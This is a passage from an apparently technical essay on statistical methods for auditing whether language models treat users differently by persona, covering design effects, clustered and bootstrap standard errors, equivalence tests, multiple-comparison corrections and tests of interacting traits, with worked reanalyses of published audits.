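Survey statisticians describe the cost of repetition with the design effect, the factor by which dependence increases the variance of an average:

design effect = 1 + (K − 1)ρ

Here K is the number of runs per question, and ρ is the correlation between two answers to the same question. If ρ is 1/3, four runs of 817 questions have a design effect of 2, so the 3,268 answers are equivalent to 1,634 independent ones. If ρ is 0.9, they are equivalent to about 880.

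Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured how repeated questions affect the standard error on MGSM, which asks the same 250 mathematics questions in ten languages. The standard error was 0.86 points when all answers were treated as independent and 1.62 points after correcting for the shared questions. The 2,500 answers therefore gave about as much information as 700 independent ones.

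In a comparison between two conditions, pairing works in the other direction. Miller gives a formula for the variance of a paired difference, which for K runs in each condition is

(ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K) / n.

Here, n is the number of questions, σ_A² and σ_B² are the average variances between runs in the two conditions, and ω² is the variance of the biography's true effect across questions. More runs shrink the σ² terms but do not change ω².

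Let r be the correlation, across questions, between the model's true accuracy with the biography and its true accuracy without it. If the spread of accuracy is similar in both conditions, the two errors in a chi-square test on K pooled runs cancel when r = 1 − 1/K, and the test gives the right standard error. For four runs, r must be 0.75. The table assumes 817 questions, four runs, and true accuracies spread evenly between 0% and 100%.

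| Correlation r | Correct standard error, in points | Standard error in the pooled chi-square test | False positives at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.43 | 1.24 | 9% |
| 0.75 | 1.24 | 1.24 | 5% |
| 0.90 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 3% |

A pooled chi-square test can therefore be too lenient or too strict. A biography that triggers refusals on a few topics but doesn't change the answers to most questions lowers r, and the test then exaggerates the evidence. A biography with a slight effect on every question keeps r high, and the test may miss the effect. The marks in the Poole-Dayan tables could be wrong in either direction, and only the results by question would show whether they are.

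All of this assumes that the questions represent a larger set of similar questions. If an auditor cares only about these 817, ω² drops out and variation between runs is the only source of error. Wang points out that some evaluations measure noise only by the spread of scores across runs, which is enough only for conclusions about the specific questions tested. Claims about how a model treats users nearly always extend beyond those questions, so their error estimates need to include ω².

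### Four remedies

**Averaging over runs.** The simplest remedy is to calculate, for each question i, the average score with the biography minus the average score without it. Calling this difference d_i and its mean d̄, the standard error is

SE = √[ Σ(d_i − d̄)² / (n(n − 1)) ].

This method handles both the pairing and the repeated runs, and it can be done in a spreadsheet. Miller warns that setting the model's temperature to zero is a poor substitute for averaging. Temperature controls how much a model's answers vary, and lowering it can turn uncertain answers into consistently right or wrong ones. In his example of a true-or-false test, setting it to zero triples the variance between questions, which more runs cannot reduce.

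**Clustered standard errors.** An auditor can keep every answer as a separate row and tell the software which rows belong to the same question. The calculation adds up the residuals within each question before squaring them:

SE = (1/N) × √[ Σ_questions (Σ_answers residual)² ]

N is the total number of rows, and each residual is a row's score difference minus the overall average. With equal numbers of runs, the result is almost identical to averaging first. The Python library *evalci* (2026) implements comparisons paired by question and clustered by repeated run. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) follows the same principle by calculating every statistic within each prompt first. For one of its measurements, treating the rows as independent would have inflated the effective sample size more than a hundredfold.

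**Bootstrapping.** A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the data. In a persona audit, it has to draw whole questions and whole biographies:

1. Draw n questions with replacement, keeping all the runs and conditions of each question together.
2. Draw biographies with replacement within each group. If the biographies come in matched pairs, draw the pairs.
3. Recalculate the difference between the groups.
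4. Repeat this several thousand times and take the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval.

**A mixed-effects logistic model.** This models the probability p_ib of a correct answer to question i after biography b:

log[p_ib / (1 − p_ib)] = α + βT_b + u_i + v_iT_b + w_b + z_ib

T_b is 1 for biographies in the group of interest and 0 for the others, so β is the group difference in log odds. The remaining terms are random effects, modeled as draws from a distribution. They represent the difficulty of the question (u_i), the way the group effect varies between questions (v_i), the overall effect of the biography (w_b), and the effect of that biography on that question (z_ib). Leaving out v_i and z_ib repeats the original mistake of treating repeated answers as more independent than they are.

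*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) recommends mixed models for studies of prompting, where a single response per prompt makes random variation look like an effect of the wording. Mixed models are the most flexible of the four remedies and the easiest to get wrong. Vohra and Ravikiran began with a mixed model for their rankings of job applicants, but when they added four times as much new data, the new sample's confidence interval was five times as wide as the original. The model had attributed much of the variation to individual names, whose effects it could not separate from that of race. It failed to converge on the combined data, so they switched to a regression with clustered errors.

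For most audits, averaging over runs and then bootstrapping questions and biographies is enough. A mixed model is more useful when the design is unbalanced, for example when biographies received different sets of questions. Its odds ratio describes the change for a given question and is usually further from 1 than one calculated from overall percentages, so a report that gives both should explain the difference.

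### When there are few questions or few biographies

The usual confidence interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent observations is approximately normally distributed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested such intervals on simulated evaluations with 3 to 100 questions. At 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it less often. Clustered and paired versions also fell short of 95%, as did bootstrap intervals.

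The failure is most obvious for rare events. If a model refuses none of 30 questions on nuclear power, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 0% to 0%. The Wilson interval, which Bowyer and colleagues recommend for a single proportion, runs from 0% to about 11%. For clustered and paired data they recommend Bayesian intervals, which combine the data with a prior distribution for the unknown accuracy. The Bayesian intervals have some advantage in their main simulations because the data are generated from the same priors used in the analysis. In further tests with mismatched priors, they still generally performed no worse than the usual intervals.

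Miller recommends intervals based on the central limit theorem for evaluations with many questions, so the disagreement hardly affects an analysis of all 817 TruthfulQA questions. It matters when an auditor divides the questions by topic, and even more for biographies, which rarely number in the hundreds.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) shows how badly a bootstrap can fail with few clusters. Qiu drew sets of 100 mathematics problems from a benchmark that generates many variants of each problem template. With ten templates, a 95% interval from resampling whole templates contained the true score 85% of the time. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 code repositories, the interval contained the true score 53% of the time with two repositories and 0% with one. A persona audit with one or two biographies per group has the same problem, because resampling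 them reveals almost nothing about how results would differ with other biographies.

Qiu instead estimated the variation between sources from earlier results and widened the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. For average accuracy, this raised coverage to between 93% and 98%. An auditor with few biographies could also take this estimate from a previous audit, if the earlier biographies and model were similar enough.

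### The pooled analysis of variance in Weeber and colleagues

The same problems affect a study by Weeber and colleagues, which itself warns about fragile methods. They used a one-way analysis of variance (ANOVA) to decide whether a cue produced differences between personas. This test compares the variation between group averages with the variation within groups, and assumes that the observations are independent. Each group contained every valid response for one persona from all seven models. For the Reddit posts, that was up to 52,500 responses per persona (500 posts × 7 models × 3 samples × 5 versions of the cue).

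If accuracy is near 65%, the test assumes a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points for the difference between two personas. A gap of 0.8 points is then enough to be significant at the paper's 0.01 level. But the 52,500 responses cover only 500 posts and five versions of the cue.

How much this matters depends on the cue. For stated identities, every persona received the same posts in the same five phrasings, so much of the variation between posts and phrasings cancels out when personas are compared. The ANOVA leaves that variation in its error term, which makes a significant result less likely. For human conversation histories, each persona had its own five conversations, and the researchers did not control their content. If individual conversations shift accuracy with a standard deviation of just 1 point, the difference between two personas has a standard error of at least 0.6 points,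 twice the value used in the test. About a quarter of comparisons would then be significant even if the groups did not differ.

The nine significant combinations for human histories are therefore less reliable than the 20 for identities stated in the user message. Pooling the models can also mislead, because a strong effect in one model can make the average significant, and opposite effects in two models can cancel out.

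The comparison between cues also needs its own test. If one cue gives a p-value of 0.009 and another gives 0.02, only the first passes the threshold, even though the two results may be nearly identical. To show that the cues disagree, an analyst has to estimate the gap between personas under each cue, subtract one gap from the other, and calculate a confidence interval for the result. Weeber and colleagues already averaged over samples and cue versions when they calculated correlations between cues. Averaging the same way before comparing personas, separately for each model, would fix much of the problem without new data. Cases where a difference reversed direction are stronger evidence than the counts, but they need this check too.

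### Significance, size and equivalence

A p-value depends on both the size of a difference and the precision of the measurement. With 52,500 responses per persona, a gap too small for any user to notice can be statistically significant, while a small audit can miss a gap that matters. In the education experiment, GPT-4 scored 79.07% on TruthfulQA for the less educated American and 81.00% in the control, a difference that was not significant. Treated as single unpaired runs, these scores give a 95% confidence interval from a drop of 5.8 points to a gain of 2.0. The result is compatible with equal treatment and with a substantial loss of accuracy.

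An equivalence test asks directly whether a difference is small enough to ignore. The auditor first fixes a margin δ, the smallest difference that would matter. The usual method, called two one-sided tests, then tries to reject two hypotheses: that the true difference is −δ or lower, and that it is +δ or higher. For an estimated difference d, the auditor can declare equivalence at the 5% level if both

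(d + δ) / SE > 1.645 and (δ − d) / SE > 1.645.

This is the same as requiring the whole 90% confidence interval to lie between −δ and +δ. If d is −0.5 points and its standard error is 1.1 points, the interval runs from −2.3 to 1.3, so the audit has shown equivalence within 3 points but not within 2.

*Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) illustrates why difference tests and equivalence tests are both needed. Its annotators compared 250 pairs of texts on a five-point scale where 3 meant equal quality. Ordinary t-tests found no significant departure from 3 on any measure, but the paper notes that this is not evidence of equivalence. It also reports equivalence tests with a margin of 0.30 points, which all eight average ratings passed.

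Vohra and Ravikiran obtained both informative and uninformative null results in their name audit. They took their margins from the effects reported in an earlier benchmark. The last two rows differ in the number of bundles, which are sets of four applications that the model ranked together.

| Comparison of Black and White applicants for jobs | Estimate | Far end of 90% interval | Margin | Equivalent? |
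|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 5 | +0.047 | 0.084 | 0.090 | Yes |
| Rank, 150 bundles | +0.03 | 0.174 | 0.067 | Not shown |
| Rank, 750 bundles | +0.008 | 0.052 | 0.067 | Yes |

The 95% interval for the rating runs from 0.002 to 0.092, so before correction for multiple tests, the difference is both significantly above zero and equivalent to zero within the margin. These findings are compatible. Black applicants may have a slight advantage, but it is probably smaller than the published one. For the ranks, the first result was inconclusive, but more data gave a useful bound. The researchers disclose that they commissioned the extra data after seeing the first estimate. They did not collect more data for loans or medical triage, where their rankings were too imprecise to rule out an effect of the published size.

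The choice of margin determines what an equivalence test can show. If the margin is based on an earlier effect, the test checks only whether that effect has recurred at full size, and smaller effects could still harm users. *Relative Bias* (2025) sets the margin at a chosen multiple of the standard deviation between baseline models' bias scores. This is reasonable for testing whether one model is unusual, but the margin widens when the baseline scores vary more, and the test misses any bias the baseline models all share. For a persona audit, the auditor should set the margin before seeing the data, based on how large a loss of accuracy or increase in refusals would matter to a user.

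Under the assumptions of the earlier table, with four runs and a correlation of 0.90, an audit needs about 2,100 questions to have an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 2 points when there is no true difference. For a margin of 1 point, it needs about 8,600. Many audits cannot run that many questions and should report the confidence interval without claiming equal treatment. Young and Matthews (2026) do something similar in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, where they describe their less precise results as "no detected difference, not proof of none".

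## Correcting for many comparisons

A test at the 0.05 level gives a false positive 5% of the time when there is no real difference. Audits run many such tests because they compare each persona with a control on several models, datasets and outcomes. If there are no real differences, the probability of at least one false positive in m independent tests is 1 − (1 − α)^m, where α is the significance threshold. At the 0.05 level, that is 40% for 10 tests and over 99% for 100. The number of tests grows fastest when audits combine traits. In *LLM GerryMandering*, Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026) tested 738 pairs of identity values per model, which would produce about 37 false positives at the 0.05 level if there were no real differences and no correction was applied.

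### How many tests the Poole-Dayan study contains

Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared 20 biographies with the control: four in the main experiment on education and English proficiency, six of highly educated users from three countries, six of less educated users from the same countries, and four in the experiment that isolates education. With three models and two datasets, this makes 120 comparisons. Splitting TruthfulQA into questions that target models' weaknesses and all others adds 24 more. The researchers mark results with p < 0.1 and report no correction for the number of tests. If no biography had any effect, chance would still produce about 12 marked results in the 120 comparisons.

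The 36 comparisons for highly educated users from the United States, Iran and China are the most vulnerable to false positives. Chance alone would give 3.6 marks on average, and the researchers found eight. If the tests were independent, chance would produce at least one mark about 98% of the time but eight or more only about 2% of the time, so some of these differences are probably real. But the tests are not independent, because the six comparisons for each model and dataset share one control score. If that score happened to be low, the scores for all six biographies would look too good by comparison. Seven of the eight marks are for Claude, and on TruthfulQA three of Claude's marks are gains and two are losses.

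The unmarked results give a rough idea of how many marks are false. Where there is no real difference, nine results in ten stay unmarked at the 0.1 level. The 28 unmarked results therefore suggest that at most about 31 comparisons have no real difference, and 31 such comparisons would produce about three of the eight marks. For the less educated users, 26 of the 36 comparisons are marked, and the same calculation gives about one false mark.

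### Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg

Corrections control one of two error rates. The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive in a set, or family, of tests. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false positives among the significant results.

- **Bonferroni** controls the family-wise error rate by dividing the threshold by the number of tests. For 36 tests at the 0.05 level, each p-value must be at most 0.05/36, or 0.0014.
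- **Holm** gives the same guarantee and never finds less. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05/36, the next with 0.05/35, and so on, and stops at the first failure.
- **Benjamini-Hochberg** controls the false discovery rate. The auditor sorts the p-values in the same way and compares the one at rank i with 0.05 × i/36. The largest p-value that meets its threshold counts as significant, and so does every smaller one.

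The Bonferroni and Holm corrections are valid no matter how the tests depend on one another. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is proven to control the false discovery rate only when tests are independent or have certain kinds of positive dependence, though it usually works well when comparisons share a control.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues do not print exact p-values, but readers can approximate them from the percentages. The table shows the five smallest of the 36 p-values approximated this way for the highly educated users, assuming one unpaired run per condition (817 questions for TruthfulQA and 1,000 for SciQ).

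| Rank | Comparison with control | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude, SciQ, Iranian woman (lower) | 0.0001 | 0.0014 | 0.0014 | 0.0014 |
| 2 | Claude, TruthfulQA, Iranian woman (lower) | 0.0063 | 0.0014 | 0.0014 | 0.0028 |
| 3 | Claude, SciQ, Iranian man (lower) | 0.0095 | 0.0014 | 0.0015 | 0.0042 |
| 4 | Claude, TruthfulQA, Chinese man (higher) | 0.042 | 0.0014 | 0.0015 | 0.0056 |
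| 5 | Llama 3, SciQ, Chinese woman (higher) | 0.12 | 0.0014 | 0.0016 | 0.0069 |

Only Claude's lower SciQ score for the Iranian woman remains significant after correction, whichever procedure the auditor uses. If the auditor treated two runs per condition as independent, three results would remain significant under Bonferroni and Holm, and four under Benjamini-Hochberg. How the auditor treats repeated runs therefore matters at least as much here as the choice of correction.

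The less educated users give a very different picture under the same assumption of one run.

| Number of significant results out of 36 | Highly educated users | Less educated users |
|---|---|---|
| Published marks (p < 0.1) | 8 | 26 |
| p < 0.05, uncorrected | 4 | 21 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | 1 | 19 |
| Holm | 1 | 13 |
| Bonferroni | 1 | 11 |

Claude's SciQ accuracy fell by 11 to 16 points for the less educated Iranian and Chinese users. The smallest of these four drops has a p-value of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶, which stays below 10⁻¹³ when multiplied by 120. No realistic number of tests could explain drops this large. But a correction accounts only for the number of tests, and the result still comes from a few biographies.

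### Gaps between the most extreme groups

Many audits summarize their results by the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups. This gap is usually above zero even when the model treats every group alike, because random error raises some scores and lowers others. If the scores have equal, independent and normally distributed errors, the expected gap is 2.1 standard errors for four groups, 3.1 for ten and 3.9 for 25. For example, if the model is about 90% accurate for all ten groups and each group has its own set of 1,000 questions, the expected gap is about 2.9 percentage points.

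*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) proves that the largest difference between groups and the variance between groups both overstate the true disparity. Slides in *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023) point out that the overstatement depends on how the auditor divides people into groups, so an audit with many small groups tends to look worse than one with a few large groups. The slides correct the variance by subtracting the average squared standard error of the group scores and replacing a negative result with zero.

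*When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026) shows how much of a gap can be noise. The researchers gave 1,055 programming problems to Gemini 2.5 Pro and described the user as one of 18 developers who differed in nationality, gender and seniority. Accuracy ranged from 63.98% for a junior, non-binary Indian developer to 67.39% for a senior Spanish man, a gap of 3.4 points. About 110 answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse between the neutral prompt and a typical persona. If all these changes were ordinary variation between runs, each score would have a standard error of about 0.7 points, and the gap between the highest and lowest scores of 18 identical personas would average about 2.6 points.

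Other gaps are too large for this explanation. Liu, Zhang and Bala (*Robust or Suggestible?*, 2025) asked models whether a cancer patient would suffer a given side effect, and added social details that should not affect the answer. When GPT-4o took the role of a general practitioner, it was right in 76.3% of 1,000 cases when the patient was described as homeless and in 51.8% when the patient was described as a homeowner. If the model were equally accurate for all four housing groups, the highest and lowest scores would differ by about 3 points on average by chance, so selecting the extremes accounts for little of this 24.5-point gap.

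### The share of questions with a significant difference

Another common way to summarize results is to count the questions that show a significant difference. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) placed real conversations from people of known demographics before 100 to 132 questions in each of five applications, such as medical advice. They tested each question for differences between groups and defined a model's sensitivity score as the share of questions with p < 0.05.

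A language model that ignored identity would score about 5% on this measure. Kearney and colleagues do not report correcting for this baseline or comparing their scores with it. They counted questions on which the statistical model failed to converge as showing no difference, which lowers the baseline somewhat. The baseline hardly matters for their many scores near or above 50%, but it matters more for non-binary users, for whom the scores were around 10 to 20%.

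With 100 independent questions, the score would rarely exceed 10% by chance. But the same conversations precede every question, and non-binary people took part in very few of them. If some of those conversations were unusual in topic or tone, they could shift the answers to many questions at once. To account for this, the auditor can run a permutation test, which involves shuffling the gender labels among participants while keeping each person's conversations together, recalculating the score, and repeating this many times. The real score should exceed nearly all the shuffled ones.

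The score also depends on the size of the group. Suppose there are as many women as men, and the true difference between them on every question is two standard errors. The sensitivity score for women would be about 52%. A group one-tenth as large that received the same treatment as the women would score only about 14%, because its averages are less precise. A lower score for non-binary users than for women is therefore no evidence that the model treats non-binary users more like men. Kearney and colleagues also fitted one statistical model across all the questions in each application. This gives the direction and size of the average difference and requires far fewer tests, so it is a better basis for comparing groups.

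### What counts as one family

Researchers must decide which tests to correct together as a family, and published audits differ in how they group them. *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models* (2026), which examined emotional responses to news headlines, corrected within each attribute, so race formed a family of six comparisons and gender a family of three. Gupta and colleagues corrected for 18 personas within each measure of code quality. Vohra and Ravikiran treated all 36 of their planned contrasts, across three domains, four groups and three question formats, as one family.

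Defining a family of tests too narrowly can leave most of the multiple-comparisons problem uncorrected. In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025) asked models to grade answers from male and female users, and saw no need for a correction because they compared only two personas. But they made that comparison for several models, and for both correct and incorrect answers. The significant differences all favored women, which is some reassurance, but the analysis still needs to account for the number of tests.

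A family of tests should include every result that the auditor could have presented as the main finding. If the claim is that one model treats one group worse on a measure chosen in advance, the family may be a single test. If the auditor looked through nine topics and reported the most striking one, the family should include all nine. Choosing among outcome measures enlarges the family in the same way. An auditor who tries 12 independent measures and reports whichever differs has a 46% chance of at least one false positive at the 0.05 level.

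Abeliuk and colleagues face this problem in their audit of Chilean names. They asked three models for advice in nine domains and measured the replies in about a dozen ways, including sentence structure, hedging, sentiment and helpfulness. Comparing users by gender and by social status takes as many as 648 tests, of which about 32 would be significant by chance. They applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction to the individual words within each comparison, but did not correct across domains, models and measures. They acknowledge this, describe patterns across domains as descriptive evidence, and recommend that auditors fix their measures in advance.

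Their text concentrates on employment advice, where status had the largest effects. GPT-4o mini's tone was 0.48 standard deviations more positive toward users with high-status names. Each domain has 354 replies for the status comparison, so if the replies are independent, the p-value is roughly 0.00001, which would survive a Bonferroni correction for all 648 tests. The differences in hedging, emphatic wording, sentence structure and helpfulness were 0.23 to 0.33 standard deviations and would not survive the correction. Even the result for tone is less secure than the p-value suggests, because the replies came from only three prompts and four first names.

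For future audits, Abeliuk and colleagues recommend hierarchical control of the false discovery rate. The auditor first tests whether each domain shows any difference, correcting across the nine domains. The auditor then tests individual measures only in the domains that pass, and corrects again there. This reduces the number of tests and matches how people read the results, starting with the domains and then moving to the details.

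When an audit controls the false discovery rate, including more tests in the family can make a result easier to declare significant. Liu and colleagues tested whether accuracy depended on the user's role for each of 25 social descriptions, and reported no correction. At the 0.05 level, 21 tests were significant for GPT-4o and four for Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B. Applying the Benjamini-Hochberg correction to each model separately leaves none of Bio-Medical-Llama's four results significant. Applying it to all 50 tests together leaves all four significant, because GPT-4o's many small p-values loosen the thresholds for both models. An auditor who chooses the family after seeing the p-values can influence the conclusion.

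### Preregistration and confirmation on new data

Preregistration fixes these choices before they can depend on the results. The auditor publishes a dated plan that names the model versions, biographies, questions, refusal codebook, primary outcome, family of tests and method of correction. Vohra and Ravikiran's primary test was whether the difference between Black and White job applicants reversed when the models ranked candidates instead of rating them. It did not, and none of the 36 planned contrasts was significant after correction. The researchers reported five later extensions separately from the planned family, so readers can tell which results came from the original plan.

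An analysis plan offers little protection if the auditor wrote it after trying many versions of the prompts and keeping the one with the largest effect. Gupta and colleagues chose the wording that most consistently made the models mention the user's identity. They explain that they wanted a setting where such effects were observable, but this means their results come from conditions that favor finding them.

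Auditors can explore freely if they reserve some data for confirmation. They might test every biography on half of the questions, pick the four most interesting differences, and test only those on the other half with a Bonferroni threshold of 0.05/4, or 0.0125. The confirmation set should also contain new biographies, as in any replication. Collecting new responses is usually cheap, so auditors have less reason than most experimenters to skip this step.

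New data also give a fair estimate of an effect that the auditor selected for its size. When Sorokovikova and colleagues asked four models what salary a user should request, 111 of 400 comparisons between personas were significant, far more than the 20 expected by chance. The researchers then combined the traits with the highest and lowest average recommendations into a "Male Asian expatriate" and a "Female Hispanic refugee", and collected new responses for both. The random error that affected the choice of traits cannot inflate the gap in the new responses, although this gap is still between two extreme personas rather than typical users.

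### What a strict correction can hide

Correction reduces false positives but makes real differences easier to miss, which can be the more serious error in an audit meant to find harm. Suppose a biography lowers accuracy by three standard errors. A single test at the 0.05 level will detect this 85% of the time. The chance of detecting it falls to 42% with a Bonferroni correction for 36 tests, and to 30% with a correction for 120.

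Strict corrections may miss a real effect in GPT-4's SciQ results from the Poole-Dayan study. Its accuracy fell by 2 to 3 points for all six less educated users in the country experiment. If each condition was run once, none of these drops is significant after a Bonferroni or Holm correction, but four are after Benjamini-Hochberg. The agreement among the six is weaker evidence because they share a control score, but the strict corrections still don't show that GPT-4 served these users equally well.

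Dividing the data too finely can also hide real differences. In another experiment, Sorokovikova and colleagues assigned personas to four models and compared pairs of personas separately in each of 18 subjects, using 100 questions per subject. Only five of the 720 tests were significant, and two survived correction. Chance alone could have produced up to 36 significant results at the 0.05 level, so finding only five suggests that the tests could detect very little. The exact version of McNemar's test cannot reach p < 0.05 unless at least six answers change, and at the low temperature the researchers used, that many may seldom have changed. Combining the subjects would have given 40 tests with 1,800 questions each.

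The results for the 18 developer personas in the study by Gupta and colleagues show the same tension. All 18 scored below the neutral prompt, eight of them with p < 0.05, but only the junior, non-binary Indian developer remained significant after any of the three corrections. The average drop, calculated from the individual figures, is about 1.7 points (1.54 in the paper). Allowing for the noise in the single neutral score, this is a little over two standard errors, which is modest evidence that adding one of these descriptions lowered accuracy.

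GPT-OSS-120B gave the opposite result. All 18 personas scored 3.4 to 5.7 points above the neutral prompt, and all 18 differences remained significant after every correction. Each comparison uses the same neutral score, so the 18 results are not independent. The researchers also excluded about a fifth of this model's replies, mostly on hard problems, because it ran out of space. If more neutral replies than persona replies were missing, every persona would look better, and no correction for the number of tests would reveal this. Rerunning the neutral prompt and comparing the number of missing replies would be more informative.

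Partial pooling is an alternative to deciding persona by persona which differences count. It treats the true effects as draws from a common distribution and moves each estimate toward the average. The share of an estimate's distance from the average that remains is

τ² / (τ² + SE²),

where τ is the standard deviation of the true effects and SE is the standard error of one persona's score. For Gemini, the 18 scores have a variance of about 0.79 squared points. Run-to-run noise could account for 0.49 of this, which leaves 0.30 for τ² and a share of about 0.4. The junior, non-binary Indian developer's drop of 3.6 points shrinks to about 2.4, and the senior Spanish man's drop of 0.2 grows to about 1.1. These figures still contain the error in the neutral score, but they are more plausible than the conclusion that one developer loses 3.6 points and the other 17 lose nothing.

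Partial pooling assumes that the auditor has no reason to expect a larger effect for one persona than for another. When the auditor does have a reason, as with education in the Poole-Dayan study, each education level should have its own average. Otherwise, pooling would pull the less educated users' scores toward those of the highly educated users and understate the harm.

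## Testing whether two traits compound

Several audits report that disadvantages compound, meaning that users with two traits fare worse than the traits' separate effects would predict. This excess is called an interaction. It is the effect of one trait among users who have the other, minus its effect among users who don't. Each of those effects is a difference between two groups, so estimating the interaction takes four groups: users with both traits, only the first, only the second, and neither.

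### Claude's refusals as a difference of differences

Poole-Dayan and colleagues report the percentage of questions that Claude 3 Opus refused for four types of user.

| Origin | High education | Low education | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3.32 | 3.01 | −0.31 |
| Foreign | 3.77 | 10.9 | +7.13 |

The interaction is 7.13 − (−0.31), or about 7.4 percentage points. If the effects of the two traits had added up, Claude would have refused 3.77 − 0.31, or about 3.5%, of the questions from less educated foreign users. Low education multiplies the odds of a refusal by 0.90 for Americans and by 3.12 for foreigners. The ratio of these odds ratios is about 3.5, where 1 would mean no interaction.

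The variance of an interaction is the sum of the variances of the four rates. With a single run of the 1,817 questions in each cell, the standard error is 1.0 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 5.4 to 9.5 points. For the ratio of odds ratios, the interval runs from 2.2 to 5.5. Both intervals are probably conservative, because they ignore the additional runs and the use of the same questions in every cell. There is therefore strong evidence that these texts have a combined effect.

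The evidence about less educated foreigners in general is weaker. If the table pools all the experiments, each US cell contains four biographies and each foreign cell six, but some differ only in the name, so there are about 14 distinct texts. If the refusal rates of biographies of the same type had a standard deviation of about 3 points, the confidence interval would just reach zero. Poole-Dayan and colleagues do not publish refusal rates for individual biographies, but Claude's accuracy on SciQ differed by more than 10 points between two texts about less educated Iranians.

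In the main experiment, both foreign users write halting English and neither American does, so Claude may have been reacting to little schooling combined with halting English, whatever the user's nationality. To separate nationality from fluency, an auditor would need a less educated Russian who writes fluently and a less educated American who writes haltingly.

### Significant in one group but not in another

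Researchers often claim an interaction because an effect is significant in one group but not in another, which is the same mistake as comparing cues by their significance. Gelman and Stern (2006) warn against this in *The Difference Between “Significant” and “Not Significant” is not Itself Statistically Significant*. A similarly titled post on Gelman's blog compares two experiments with estimated effects of 25 and 10, each with a standard error of 10. Only the first effect is significant (p = 0.012), but the difference between them is 15 with a standard error of 14, which could easily be due to chance. *It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) points out that even p-values as far apart as 0.005 and 0.2 can come from effects that do not differ significantly.

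The mistake is common in good journals. Nieuwenhuis, Forstmann and Wagenmakers (2011), in *Erroneous analyses of interactions in neuroscience*, reviewed 513 articles from five leading journals and found 157 that compared two effects in a way that made the mistake possible. Of these, 79 made it and 78 tested the difference correctly. They were convinced that a correct test would still have supported the claim in about a third of the faulty articles.

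Poole-Dayan and colleagues write that low education significantly compounds the effects of country of origin. They base this on separate chi-square tests of each biography against the control and report no test of the interaction. Their published accuracies are enough to estimate it. The table shows the change in accuracy from high to low education for a foreign user, minus the same change for an American user. Negative numbers mean that the traits compounded. Figures for the country experiment are averages of the male and female versions.

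| Model and dataset | Education experiment, Iran | Country experiment, Iran | Country experiment, China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus, SciQ | −23.1 | −9.0 | −8.6 |
| Claude 3 Opus, TruthfulQA | −8.7 | +4.6 | −3.3 |
| Llama 3, SciQ | −17.8 | +0.5 | −2.4 |
| Llama 3, TruthfulQA | +4.5 | +1.9 | +3.8 |
| GPT-4, SciQ | −1.4 | −1.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | +0.6 | +3.7 | +1.1 |

If each score comes from one unpaired run, the standard errors are between 1 and 3 points for SciQ and about 3 points for TruthfulQA. The traits clearly compound for Claude on SciQ, with both sets of texts and both countries. Claude's interaction on TruthfulQA appears only in the education experiment. Llama 3 shows a large interaction on SciQ with one set of biographies and none with the other. GPT-4 shows no clear interaction anywhere, and its losses on SciQ in the country experiment are similar for all three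 countries.

Abeliuk and colleagues recommend crossing traits and estimating the interaction, and note that few audits do so. Their own study crosses gender with social status, but the main text describes the results for men and women separately. In employment advice from GPT-4o mini, high status made sentence structure more complex for men (0.69 standard deviations) but not significantly for women. The effect was 0.33 for both genders together, so it must have been close to zero for women. With about 177 replies per gender, the gap between the effects for men and women is more than three standard errors if the replies are independent, so the interaction may be real.

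They also report that status had a smaller effect on tone for women (0.32) than overall (0.48). Even if the effect for men was as large as 0.64, the difference between men and women would be only about 1.5 standard errors. Only the first result would pass a direct test for an interaction, though both look like interactions when the data are split by gender.

### Worse than either trait alone

Other audits call a combination intersectional when its members fare worse than people with either trait alone. Traits whose effects simply add up also meet this criterion. If low education adds 2 refusals per 100 questions and foreign origin adds 3, users with both traits receive 5 more refusals per 100. This is worse than the result for either trait alone, but it involves no interaction between them.

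Rahul and colleagues measured how often this criterion finds interactions that don't exist. They had models fill in personality and mental health questionnaires about Indian people described to them, then used the answers to build 150 artificial datasets in which traits had separate effects but never interacted. Combined with the significance test that audits normally use, the criterion wrongly flagged an average of 66.1 of 738 pairs of traits per dataset. That test shuffles identities among the people, which removes the separate effects along with any interaction, so it tests whether identity has any effect at all.

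Their alternative predicts each combination by adding the separate effects, then tests only the difference from that prediction. It flagged an average of 0.09 pairs per dataset in data with no interactions. When the researchers planted interactions, it found 84% of them, while the older criterion found 32% even with a corrected test. On real answers from 13 open models, the new method flagged an average of 22 of the 738 pairs per model, and the older criterion, with its usual test, flagged 52. Only about nine pairs per model were on both lists.

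Gupta, Patil and colleagues (2026) claim in *Compounding Disadvantage* that effects "compound non-additively". They described students in India and the United States to four models, asked the models to explain mathematics and science problems to those students, and measured the reading level of the explanations. In one of their main comparisons, explanations for high-income students at India's elite institutes of technology were 1.15 grade levels more complex than those for low-income students at state colleges.

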